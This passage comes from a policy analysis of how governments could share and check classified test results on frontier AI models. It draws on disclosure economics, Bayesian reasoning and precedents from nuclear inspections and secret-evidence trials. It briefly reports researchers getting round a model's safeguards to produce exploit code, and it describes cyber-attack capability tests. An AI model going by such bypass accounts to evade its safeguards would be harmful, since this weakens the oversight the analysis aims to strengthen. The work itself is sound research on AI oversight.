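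Thurnherr's questions would have led officials to do much the same thing. Leaking the methods would have been dangerous, so the United States told a trusted ally about them but, as far as anyone has reported, not the Network. However, the framework sorts information into whole categories, whereas the American government divided a single finding, publishing its existence and restricting the details. Those details also appear to have passed between intelligence agencies. Although they came from tests of AI models, no public account gives CAISI or AISI a role in passing them on.

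### Other testers and incident alerts

Outside Britain and the United States, governments have published less about their tests of particular frontier models. France's institute, INESIA, was set up in 2025 and brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, under the prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry. This structure gives it a natural route to secret information. France has taken part in the Network's joint tests, but INESIA appears to have published much less than AISI on named models. Limited access may be part of the reason, since American developers have announced early-access agreements mainly with the American and British institutes.

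Some governments are trying to agree to share alerts, which is less demanding than sharing test results. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not sign.

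A dangerous test result might not count as an AI incident, since nothing has yet gone wrong. A shared definition of an AI incident, one of the items in Thurnherr's first tier, therefore matters in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, so in principle they could alert other countries to a problem that the US government had not announced, though their conduct in the encryption case suggests that they would ask the US government first.

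The United States has also proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Rivals could use such a mechanism to warn each other without handing over their test files, but the recipient would have to decide how far to believe the warning.

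## How much a sanitised summary can prove

How far an agency should believe a warning depends on how much of the test behind it the agency can check. A government that removes the secret parts of a finding may be left with a long report missing a few paragraphs, or with a single sentence. The possibilities fall roughly into six grades:

| Grade | What the recipient gets | What the recipient can check |
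|---|---|---|
| Full record | Test items, reference answers, transcripts and marks | Whether the marks are right and the questions fit the threat |
| Redacted report | The institute's own report with passages removed | The reasoning in what remains, and roughly how much is missing |
| Scores with method | Results, number of attempts, elicitation effort, graders and comparisons | How strong the evidence is statistically, and whether the testers tried hard enough |
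| Verdict against a known threshold | A statement that the model does or doesn't meet a published definition | What exactly the institute is claiming, and whether other public evidence fits |
| Verdict against a secret threshold | A statement that the model is above or below an undisclosed line | Whether the institute's verdicts on different models are consistent |
| Bare warning | A statement that something is dangerous | Who issued it, and whether they act as if they believe it |

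A recipient needs its own specialists to make full use of the top grade. The order of the next two grades depends on how much the censor removes, since a heavily redacted report can be less useful than one page of scores.

A summary that gives scores and explains how they were obtained lets readers check a good deal. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. A statistician can calculate from the 3 successes in 10 attempts that the model's true success rate probably lies between 7 and 65 per cent. Someone told only that the model "can complete the range" would not know whether it succeeds rarely or almost always.

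Whoever applies a published threshold is committed to its definition. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, without human help. A foreign institute can compare each part of that definition with its own results and ask, for example, whether the systems were hardened. It still can't tell whether the model passed the threshold easily or barely. If the threshold is secret, as the NSA's is, the institute can't make the comparison at all.

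The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Foreign governments had even less information, so they could tell that the US government was worried enough to act but not whether it had good reason.

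### What a verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on what a recipient loses further down the table. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. If an institute announced that every model it tested was "dangerous", its announcements would be neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and should not change anyone's mind.

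Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The institute's test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5, or 18. If the model tests positive, and the agency reads the full report and is satisfied that the institute ran the test honestly, the odds rise to 18 to 4, or about 82 per cent. The remaining doubt comes from the test's own errors.

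Suppose the agency receives only the verdict, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the institute would have said "dangerous" whatever it found. The probability of that verdict is then 93 per cent for a dangerous model (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) and 33.5 per cent for a safe one (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05). The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.8, and the agency should put the chance of danger at about 41 per cent.

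An "all clear" can become weaker evidence in the same way. An "all clear" from an institute that the agency trusts lowers the agency's estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the institute would have offered reassurance whatever it found, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent.

| Chance of danger, starting from 20% | Agency trusts the institute | 30% chance of automatic alarm | 30% chance of automatic reassurance |
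|---|---|---|---|
| After "dangerous" | 82% | 41% | 82% |
| After "all clear" | 3% | 3% | 9% |

If the agency suspects the institute of favouring one verdict, it has reason to doubt only that verdict. A government's warnings about its own companies are therefore easier to believe than its reassurances, because the agency would expect any bias to favour those companies.

A more accurate test does little to make a distrusted institute's verdict more convincing. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the institute would raise the alarm whatever the result, even a test that never made a mistake could not raise the likelihood ratio above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, or the agency's estimate above about 45 per cent. The institute would gain more by showing that its verdict depended on the result, for instance by letting an outsider confirm that it had set the pass mark before the test.

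Members of an international agency would also disagree about the chance of bias. On the same figures, an ally that put it at 5 per cent should conclude from a "dangerous" verdict that the risk is about 70 per cent, while a rival that put it at 60 per cent should conclude that the risk is about 28 per cent. Both could reason correctly from the same verdict and still vote differently.

A second institute's verdict helps if the two institutes have different motives and make different mistakes. Under that condition, two verdicts of "dangerous", each with the 30 per cent doubt attached, would raise the agency's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 per cent to about 66 per cent, and a third would raise it to about 84 per cent. Three such verdicts would therefore be about as strong evidence as one full report.

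Nobody can measure the 30 per cent directly, and bias is usually a matter of degree, with an institute more likely to shade a borderline result than to invent one. But testers with an interest in the outcome have misled the public before. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A government institute has no product to sell, but it may answer to ministers who want their country's AI companies to do well.

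### What a missing method hides

An institute's honest verdict can still prove very little if it rests on few attempts. Suppose the institute reports that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task. If the model made 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would still fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. If it made 300 attempts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit after n failures and no successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n for large n.

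The number of attempts can determine whether the verdict is useful. In another invented example, a dangerous model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and a safe one never does, and the agency again starts by putting the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 per cent. Twenty failed attempts lower that estimate only to about 14 per cent, while 300 lower it to below 0.1 per cent. If the institute doesn't disclose the number, and the agency thinks 20 and 300 equally likely, its estimate falls only to about 8 per cent, even if the institute ran 300 attempts.

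These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Three hundred attempts at one question reveal less about a model than ten attempts at each of thirty questions.

Elicitation effort is harder to quantify, but testers can at least report their budget. For The Last Ones, AISI states how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) each model could use. Some older models had fifteen runs with up to 10 million tokens, but only five of those runs continued to 100 million, so readers can see that the comparison at the larger budget rests on fewer runs.

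On a different set of AISI cyber tasks, two models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours. The set didn't have enough harder tasks to find the models' limits, so the upper end of AISI's estimate of their ability is very uncertain. A summary that said only "passed" would be true, but it would leave out this limitation of the test.

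The impression a summary gives also depends on which statistics it includes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrowly defined challenges at least once. On another of the firm's test suites, which uses real software and hardware, the model's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 39 per cent on hard ones and zero at the top level, "Elite". An official could accurately say that the model solved more than 90 per cent of one set of challenges to alarm people, or that it solved none of the hardest challenges in another to calm them.

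A score also needs a comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers say a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. A model that beats undergraduates on a virology test is much less worrying than one that beats virologists.

The June directive shows how much a comparison with other models can change the assessment of a risk. The concern began when Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. On that account, the bypass was real but gave an attacker almost nothing that other models did not already offer.

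Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had validated the claims, and warned against presuming either side to be right. If the government's letter had named the tasks and the comparison models, outsiders with access to those models could have started checking the same day.

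### Silence and vague statements

Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more than the buyer. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of the theory falls into two groups. In one, the seller can withhold information but can't lie, because the buyer can verify whatever the seller says. In the other, the seller can say anything. An agency that receives a sanitised finding is between these two cases, because it can verify some of the finding but not all of it.

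*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the first case with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to disclose the true number, even when it is low.

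Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. In a second version, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This is a sensible way to read a one-page summary of a long test if the institute chose which results to include.

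Which findings are unfavourable depends on the government sending the summary. A government that wants to sell a model abroad would prefer to hide signs of danger, while one that wants support for export controls would prefer to hide signs of safety. The second government's silence about a rival's model might therefore be mildly reassuring.

Both models depend on the buyer knowing that the seller has the information and is free to disclose it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers still keep some information to themselves. Later economists built on this work to answer that outsiders often can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. As *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) explains, investors then wonder whether the manager knows nothing or knows something bad, and managers disclose only part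 of what they know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller says nothing after a bad result, and the buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

Classification gives the institute a similar excuse for silence. The agency knows that the institute has a result, but can't tell whether the institute is withholding it by choice or because the law requires it. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that one model in five is dangerous and the test is always right. The institute announces every safe result that it is free to release, and no others. If it is always free to speak, silence means the model is dangerous. If secrecy rules block half of all results, whether safe or dangerous, the chance of danger after silence is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 33 per cent. If they block nine results in ten,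 it is 22 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent the agency started with.

A government that expects embarrassing results has a reason to classify widely, because when secrecy is routine, withholding any one result doesn't look suspicious. An agency could limit this by agreeing in advance that the institute will issue a statement on every model it tests, in a fixed form and by a fixed date, and will name the law that prevents it from filling in any missing part. An institute that left out only the embarrassing results would then be easier to catch.

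A sender can mislead in a different way when the recipient can't verify its claims. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in equilibrium, a sender with private information about a quantity reports only a range that contains it. Under some further assumptions, the reports are more informative, in the sense that the recipient does better, when the two sides' preferences are closer.

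A standard numerical version of their model shows why. Danger runs from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely beforehand. The agency wants to match its response to the true level, but the institute wants a response 10 points stronger. If the institute gave exact figures, the agency would expect exaggeration and subtract 10, so the institute would add more, until the figures became meaningless. The institute can still credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", and the agency responds with the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. When the true level is 30, the institute wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 when the level is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

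The institute could credibly use five ranges if it wanted a response only 2 points stronger, but its reports would carry no information if it wanted one 25 or more points stronger. The ranges also widen with severity, so an institute that wants a stronger response is least precise about the most dangerous models. With five ranges, the mildest covers 4 points and the most severe covers 36.

Real institutes face pressures that this model leaves out. They report repeatedly, and an institute whose claims turn out to be false will find it harder to persuade anyone next time. Readers may also be able to check parts of a summary later, once the developer releases the AI model or a software maker repairs a flaw.

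Grossman's paper explains that when buyers can't verify a car's quality, a seller can still offer a warranty against breakdowns, which anyone can observe. An institute could do something comparable by adding a prediction to its secret finding, such as the score the model will get on a public test after release. A correct prediction wouldn't prove the secret finding, but an institute that had badly misjudged the model would probably get the prediction wrong. The institute could register the prediction before other governments have access to the model, so that they can see it did not adjust the figure afterwards.

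### The minimum contents of a summary

Courts have legal standards for summaries of secret evidence, but there is no agreed standard for summaries of classified AI tests. A useful starting point is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues produced in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies and elsewhere. It is for developers' public reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. The checklist covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could satisfy every item with a weak test, but the report would give readers enough information to see that it was weak.

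Much of the checklist could go into a page or two about a classified test. The second column below gives an invented example of each item, written so as to disclose little:

| What to include | A less sensitive form |
|---|---|
| The claim: which attacker, what kind of harm, and what result would have led to the opposite verdict | "A small team without weapons experience"; an outside body holds the pass mark, fixed before testing |
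| The version of the model, and which safeguards were on | "The release version, with refusals removed" |
| The number of tasks and attempts, the type of score, and its margin of error | "More than 100 attempts on at least 20 tasks; average success between 10 and 25 per cent" |
| The elicitation effort | "Five specialists for six weeks, with software tools" |
| The comparison with people or older models | "Clearly better than science graduates with internet access" |
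| The graders, and any serious disagreement among them | "Two graders marked each answer separately; one disputed the conclusion" |
| What the institute left out, and who has checked the summary against the full record | "We omitted the task descriptions; a second body read the file and confirms this text" |

Rounding loses little information. If an institute reports no successes in "more than 100" attempts when it really made 300, the upper limit a recipient can put on the success rate rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, which is still far more useful than having no number. Effort can be rounded too, because the recipient mainly needs to know whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month.

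Intelligence officials may reply, with some justification, that these details are themselves sensitive. Elicitation methods are useful to attackers, and Thurnherr adds that leaked results could direct rivals to lines of research they had not thought promising. Even a risk estimate could motivate someone to try to gain access to a model. An attacker could also use a model's success rate in cyber attacks to estimate how many times to try.

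An institute can describe the effort behind an evaluation without revealing its method. An attacker who learns that five specialists worked for six weeks doesn't learn which prompts they used. The attacker could learn something about the institute's resources from the number of attempts, but nothing about how to build a weapon. The comparison with people working without the model is riskier to share, because saying that some graduates succeeded without it confirms that public sources are enough. An institute could report the improvement without the starting level, but the agency would then find it harder to judge how serious the improvement was.

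Readers could still work out a secret by comparing summaries. Fixed reporting categories would reduce this risk more than case-by-case editing, because the institute would release the same few facts about every model and reviewers could assess once what the whole series might reveal.

STREAM suggests leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a national institute, and publishing a statement from that party. This suits companies, but here the national institute's own claims are the ones that need checking. A statement from the same institute would add almost nothing, and one from another agency of the same government might not add much more. The international agency would want a statement from someone who had read the classified file and would lose something by vouching for a false summary.

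For some nuclear tests, reviewers may refuse to release even a rounded score. The institute could still ask to report how many attempts it made, how long its specialists worked, which safeguards were off and who checked the file, since none of that describes a weapon. These facts are most useful for supporting an "all clear", whose credibility depends on how hard the testers tried. They help less with a finding of danger. To assess one, the agency needs to know what the model added to public knowledge, and a government can hardly explain that without identifying the step it wants to keep secret.

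## How nuclear inspectors and courts have handled secret evidence

Governments have often brought serious accusations to nuclear inspectors and criminal courts while withholding part of the evidence. In several cases someone was later able to check the accusation, but no outsider has yet checked the results of a classified test of an AI model's ability to help with nuclear weapons.

### Iraq: spying through the inspectors, and forged papers

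After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq hid a good deal, so UNSCOM depended on governments for leads. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for UNSCOM, and governments lent it many of its inspectors. The inspectors could check these leads themselves by going to the buildings.

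The trouble came from information passing from the inspections to governments. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications, partly through equipment hidden in the commission's own monitoring system. Iraq had for years called the inspectors spies. The inspectors had left in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a commission whose staff worked for the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

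An AI agency that borrowed its testers from national institutes would face the same suspicion. A Chinese developer might refuse to open its models to a team that included CAISI staff, even if those staff were honest, because it would expect them to report back to the US government.

In 2002 Britain published a dossier saying that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President Bush repeated the claim in January 2003. IAEA inspectors could do little with the claim without documents, so the agency asked the US government for the evidence. In February the US handed over papers it had received from another government. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), since declassified, says the papers suggested that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of "pure uranium". The Americans told the inspectors that they "could not confirm these reports" but were still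 concerned.

The IAEA compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, VOA reported. One letter from 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and the specific allegations were unfounded (The Irish Times, *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN*). Independent experts had also examined the papers (Warrick 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). Four days after ElBaradei's statement, the CIA paper stated that the United States did not dispute the finding. The inspectors took about a month to discredit the documents behind a claim that had been public for more than five months.

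This didn't stop the war, which began on 20 March, or end the argument. Britain said it had separate intelligence, and an official British review concluded in 2004 that the claim about Africa had been well founded. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had sought foreign uranium after 1991. Exposing the forgery discredited the papers, but the public still could not check the British claim because outsiders could not examine the intelligence behind it.

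ElBaradei also said that "a number of states" had provided the documents. Governments share intelligence with one another, so an agency can easily mistake one source for several. In the previous section's example, three independent verdicts of "dangerous" raised the estimated risk to about 84 per cent. If all three institutes had relied only on the same American report, the estimate should be 41 per cent, the same as for a single verdict.

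### Iran: evidence the accused could not keep

In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA material that it said came from a secret Iranian weapons programme. The "alleged studies" documentation, as the agency called it, described work on uranium compounds, on high explosives, and on fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. Other states added information later. Much of the material reached the IAEA only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it did not allow the agency to give Iran copies, though inspectors could show Iranian officials some of the pages at meetings.

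Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page paper that called the documents forgeries but accepted that some of the people and organisations named in them were real. Iran also objected, reasonably, that it could not be expected to answer documents it had not been given. Somebody who has only seen a forged letter on a screen can do little more than deny it, without a copy to check for a wrong date or signature, as the IAEA had done with the Niger papers. ElBaradei asked the suppliers to let the agency hand over copies, and the agency reported in 2009 that the suppliers' restrictions were making detailed discussion with Iran harder. But Iran didn't need copies to explain what its own engineers had been doing, and for years it declined to discuss much of that.

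In November 2011 the agency partly avoided the restriction by writing its own account of the allegations. An annex to its report on Iran set out what the information indicated under 12 headings without reproducing the documents. The agency judged the information to be "overall, credible". According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), it did so because the information came from many independent sources, including the agency's own work and Iran itself, and was consistent in its technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. Consistency alone would have been weak support, since a careful forger would also keep such details consistent.

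Iran agreed in July 2015 to answer the outstanding questions. The agency based them on the 2011 annex, so Iran was replying to specific claims, and inspectors could compare its replies with what they saw in the country. They got very different amounts of help from this, depending on the claim:

| Claim in the information | What the agency could check | What it concluded in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops made parts for the missile payload | Videos of three workshops, and visits to the two still operating | The workshops matched the description; nothing new about the project itself |
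| A large cylinder for explosives tests stood at the Parchin military site | Satellite images, a visit and samples | The images supported its presence in 2000; it was not in the main building in 2015 |
| Iran developed very fast detonators | Iran's explanations, a video and some test results | The detonators had features relevant to a weapon, but such detonators also have growing civilian and conventional military uses |
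| The programme had kilograms of uranium metal | An inventory at a research laboratory | Any such quantity would be within the uncertainty of the measurements |
| Iran modelled a nuclear device on computers | Iranian publications that shared some wording and parameters with the reported studies | The modelling took place, but was incomplete and fragmented |
| Iran prepared for a nuclear test | No new information after 2011 | The agency added nothing to the original claim |

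Parchin shows how delay can weaken an inspection. The IAEA first asked to see the location in February 2012 but did not get there until September 2015. In the meantime, commercial satellites photographed Iran shrouding the main building, altering its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the agency's samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. When Iran produced an aerial photograph to contest the satellite evidence, the agency obtained new images from several sources, which again supported the presence of the cylinder. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify anything there.

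The agency also corrected information that counted against Iran. It concluded that one sign that Iran had manufactured a neutron source was weaker than it first thought. It also changed the location it gave for a large explosives experiment, from "in the region of" Marivan to a site called Marivan. A recipient that publishes such corrections gives the accused some reason to believe that it is not just repeating what its suppliers told it.

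The IAEA found that Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without coordination. It said it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Its board adopted a resolution on the report in December, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015). The IAEA then circulated Iran's own assessment of the report as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). In 2018 Israel released documents that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents gave much more detail about the AMAD Plan, a weapons effort that Iran had denied to the inspectors. Israel was not a neutral source, but the documents were consistent with the IAEA's earlier finding.

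The IAEA used evidence that the accused had never been allowed to keep. It could do so because many of the claims were about workshops, buildings and people that it could find for itself, though it needed ten years.

### MH17: a satellite claim that prosecutors gave up

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. *MH-17 Trial* (Wolffenbuttel, 2021) quotes the US Secretary of State, who said three days later, "We detected a launch from that area." A more specific written statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that US intelligence had detected the launch of an SA-11, the Western name for the Buk missile, about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne when contact with the aircraft was lost.

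The United States admits having military systems that detect missile launches, but keeps secret how they work. Dutch prosecutors, who led the criminal case, explained that an enemy who understood such a system could evade it. Wolffenbuttel gives an earlier example from Bosnia, where Serb forces learned how revealing satellite images could be and began waiting for weather that would hide them.

Dutch law lets an intelligence service contribute to a prosecution without opening its files to everyone in the courtroom. The service writes an official report that leaves out its sources, and a designated prosecutor may then read all the underlying information needed to judge whether the report is accurate. The Dutch police list the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, among the bodies that gave information to the MH17 investigators.

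The American statement fell outside this procedure, because the law covers only Dutch services. The United States made an exception and let the Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor check it. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, he travelled to the United States, heard a briefing from several officials, and read classified and unclassified documents. He did not see all the underlying research and metadata, but he reported that the sources he had consulted supported the statement.

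Lawyers for Oleg Pulatov, the only one of the four accused who was represented at the trial, were not satisfied with this and asked to question the official who had signed the statement. The court decided to ask again for the satellite material because nobody had done so since 2016, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 3 July 2020* (2020). The Americans pointed to their existing memorandum and their "obligation to protect intelligence sources and methods", and the investigating judge could see no other way to get the data, according to the court's *Summary of the day, 7 June 2021* (2021).

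The prosecutors then said they would not use the memorandum as evidence. In the Public Prosecution Service's *Court session 24 June 2021* (2021), they argued that questioning the official would be pointless because he was bound to secrecy. They conceded that the memorandum had "limited probative value" and argued that it could not harm Pulatov because nobody was relying on it.

Wolffenbuttel, who had once worked at the law firm defending Pulatov, had similarly argued that foreign intelligence the defence cannot test should serve only as a lead to other evidence. International courts have similar rules. Rule 70 of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let prosecutors accept confidential information to find new evidence. They could not reveal the original information without the supplier's consent, or use it in court without first disclosing it to the accused.

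The case against the accused survived because there was plenty of other evidence. Sight lines from photographs of the missile's smoke trail, taken in two towns, crossed slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne. Dutch forensic scientists examined the camera and memory card used for one set, and the national weather institute confirmed the time. Satellite images showed a burnt patch and fresh tracks that had not been in the field the day before the crash. The Public Prosecution Service (2021) noted in its closing speech that the tracks were over three metres wide and that the chassis of a Buk launcher is 3.25 metres wide. Investigators also had intercepted calls, phone-mast data, and a fragment of the missile's warhead from a crew member's body.

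In November 2022 the court found that a Buk missile launched from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi had destroyed the aircraft. It convicted three men in their absence and acquitted Pulatov. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) doesn't list the American statement as evidence, although the court placed the launch in the area the statement had named. The secret claim was accurate but contributed nothing to the proof in court, though it may well have helped investigators earlier.

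The court treated another kind of secrecy more leniently. M58, a witness who had fought with the separatists, gave evidence without revealing his identity to the public. The court relied partly on unpublished information to confirm some of his story, and it accepted his account of the launch. But Pulatov's lawyers had questioned M58 for several days in front of an investigating judge, whereas they never got to question anyone about the American sensors. M58's account also agreed with the photographs and the marks in the field.

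The MH17 court's treatment of Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, is also relevant to national AI institutes. The company disputed the launch location. The court accepted that the company knew the weapon better than most, but noted that it belonged to a government with a stake in the result and was under sanctions over MH17. The court would give the company's findings weight only if they were verifiable and the reasoning was transparent and reproducible. An expert from the company answered questions for seven full days but, according to Public Prosecution Service lawyers, did not clearly explain the data and methods. A government institute that tests its own country's AI models is in a similar position, at least in the eyes of rival states. If it withheld its data, it could fail to persuade them even after days of answering their questions.

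### What courts require in place of the secret

The US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets the most exact standard for replacing secret evidence with a substitute. When a classified document is relevant to a criminal defence, the government can ask to replace it with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. The judge compares the substitute with the original and must allow it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If no substitute meets this standard and the Attorney General still refuses to release the document, the judge normally dismisses the charges, but can instead dismiss only some of them or decide the disputed point against the government.

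The US government has lost cases by withholding classified information. In 1989 a judge dismissed the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica charged over the Iran-Contra affair, after the Attorney General refused to let classified information about the agency's activities be disclosed at trial.

Whether a summary passes this test depends on the defence. Suppose a government penalised a developer for releasing a model that a secret evaluation had found dangerous. If the developer says that it retrained the model before release, it needs to know which version the evaluators tested and when, and a summary can include this. If it says that the graders marked wrong answers as right, no summary is enough, because the dispute is about the answers themselves. The minimum summary described in the previous section would therefore be fair to only some accused developers.

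European judges have focused on what the accused must be told. In *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without charge. A British tribunal heard some of the evidence in secret. Special advocates, who were lawyers with security clearances, could see this evidence and argue for the detainee, but normally could not discuss it with him once they had seen it.

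The court accepted this arrangement only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. An allegation that he attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates would meet the standard even if the source remained secret, because he might have an alibi. The court found violations in four detainees' cases. Two of them had seen evidence that they raised money, but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism. Britain had told the other two little beyond the allegation that they belonged to groups connected with al-Qaeda.

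"Your model is dangerous" is an allegation of that second sort, too general for a developer to answer. "The version you sent us on 3 May completed the following kind of task, with its refusals removed" is closer to the allegation about the training camp, because the developer could check its own records and respond. When a model is tested for nuclear-weapons knowledge, though, the kind of task may itself be secret.

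The *Kadi II* judgment (2013) concerned an international body that had acted on information from states, a position unusually close to that of an AI agency. A Security Council committee had put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. After he won a first case, the European Commission sent him the committee's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

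The EU's Court of Justice found most of the reasons for listing Kadi specific enough for him to answer. He denied them, and the EU authorities had produced no evidence to support them. The court required at least one reason to have a sufficiently solid factual basis, so Kadi won again, although the UN had already taken him off its list in October 2012. The court also held that authorities can't use secrecy to keep evidence from the judges, but that the judges may agree to keep it from the person concerned.

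If an AI agency named a developer as dangerous based on an American summary, and the EU then penalised the developer, the developer could challenge the penalty in the same court. The EU would need either its own evidence or American permission to show the judges the file. A well-written summary would help the developer understand the accusation but would not prove it.

In June 2008, judges at the International Criminal Court halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, days before his trial was due to open, because of confidentiality promises the prosecutor had made. Article 54 of the court's statute lets the prosecutor accept information in confidence if it is used solely to find new evidence. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents this way, most of them from the UN. Some might have helped the defence, but the suppliers had not agreed to let the prosecutor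 disclose them, even to the judges.

The suppliers then let the judges read the documents, and the judges lifted the halt in November. The trial began in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012 of using child soldiers. The documents would have caused much less trouble if the prosecutor had obtained permission at the start for the judges to see them. An AI agency should get the same kind of permission before it accepts a government's file, because the government has less reason to grant it afterwards.

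International courts have had little success forcing governments to hand over secrets. In 2006, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set aside an order to produce intercepted material after the United States and NATO requested a review (Cogan, 2017).

### When secret evidence held up

Secret claims were most useful when they led to something the recipient could examine without the supplier's help. The workshops in Iran had addresses, and the Niger papers had signatures that inspectors could compare with real ones. The American statement on MH17 also named a place, about which investigators had strong evidence from other sources. The claim that "Iraq has sought uranium from Africa" included no detail that anyone could check. A government that can't release its evidence can still help a recipient by including a detail that would be easy to disprove if it were false.

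Who had read the original also mattered. The Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor was cleared and, as far as anyone knows, honest, but he worked for the side that wanted a conviction and had not seen everything. An American judge applying the 1980 Act has no stake in the prosecution, and a British special advocate argues for the accused. An AI agency would benefit more from one sceptical reader with full access than from several friendly governments that had seen only part of the material.

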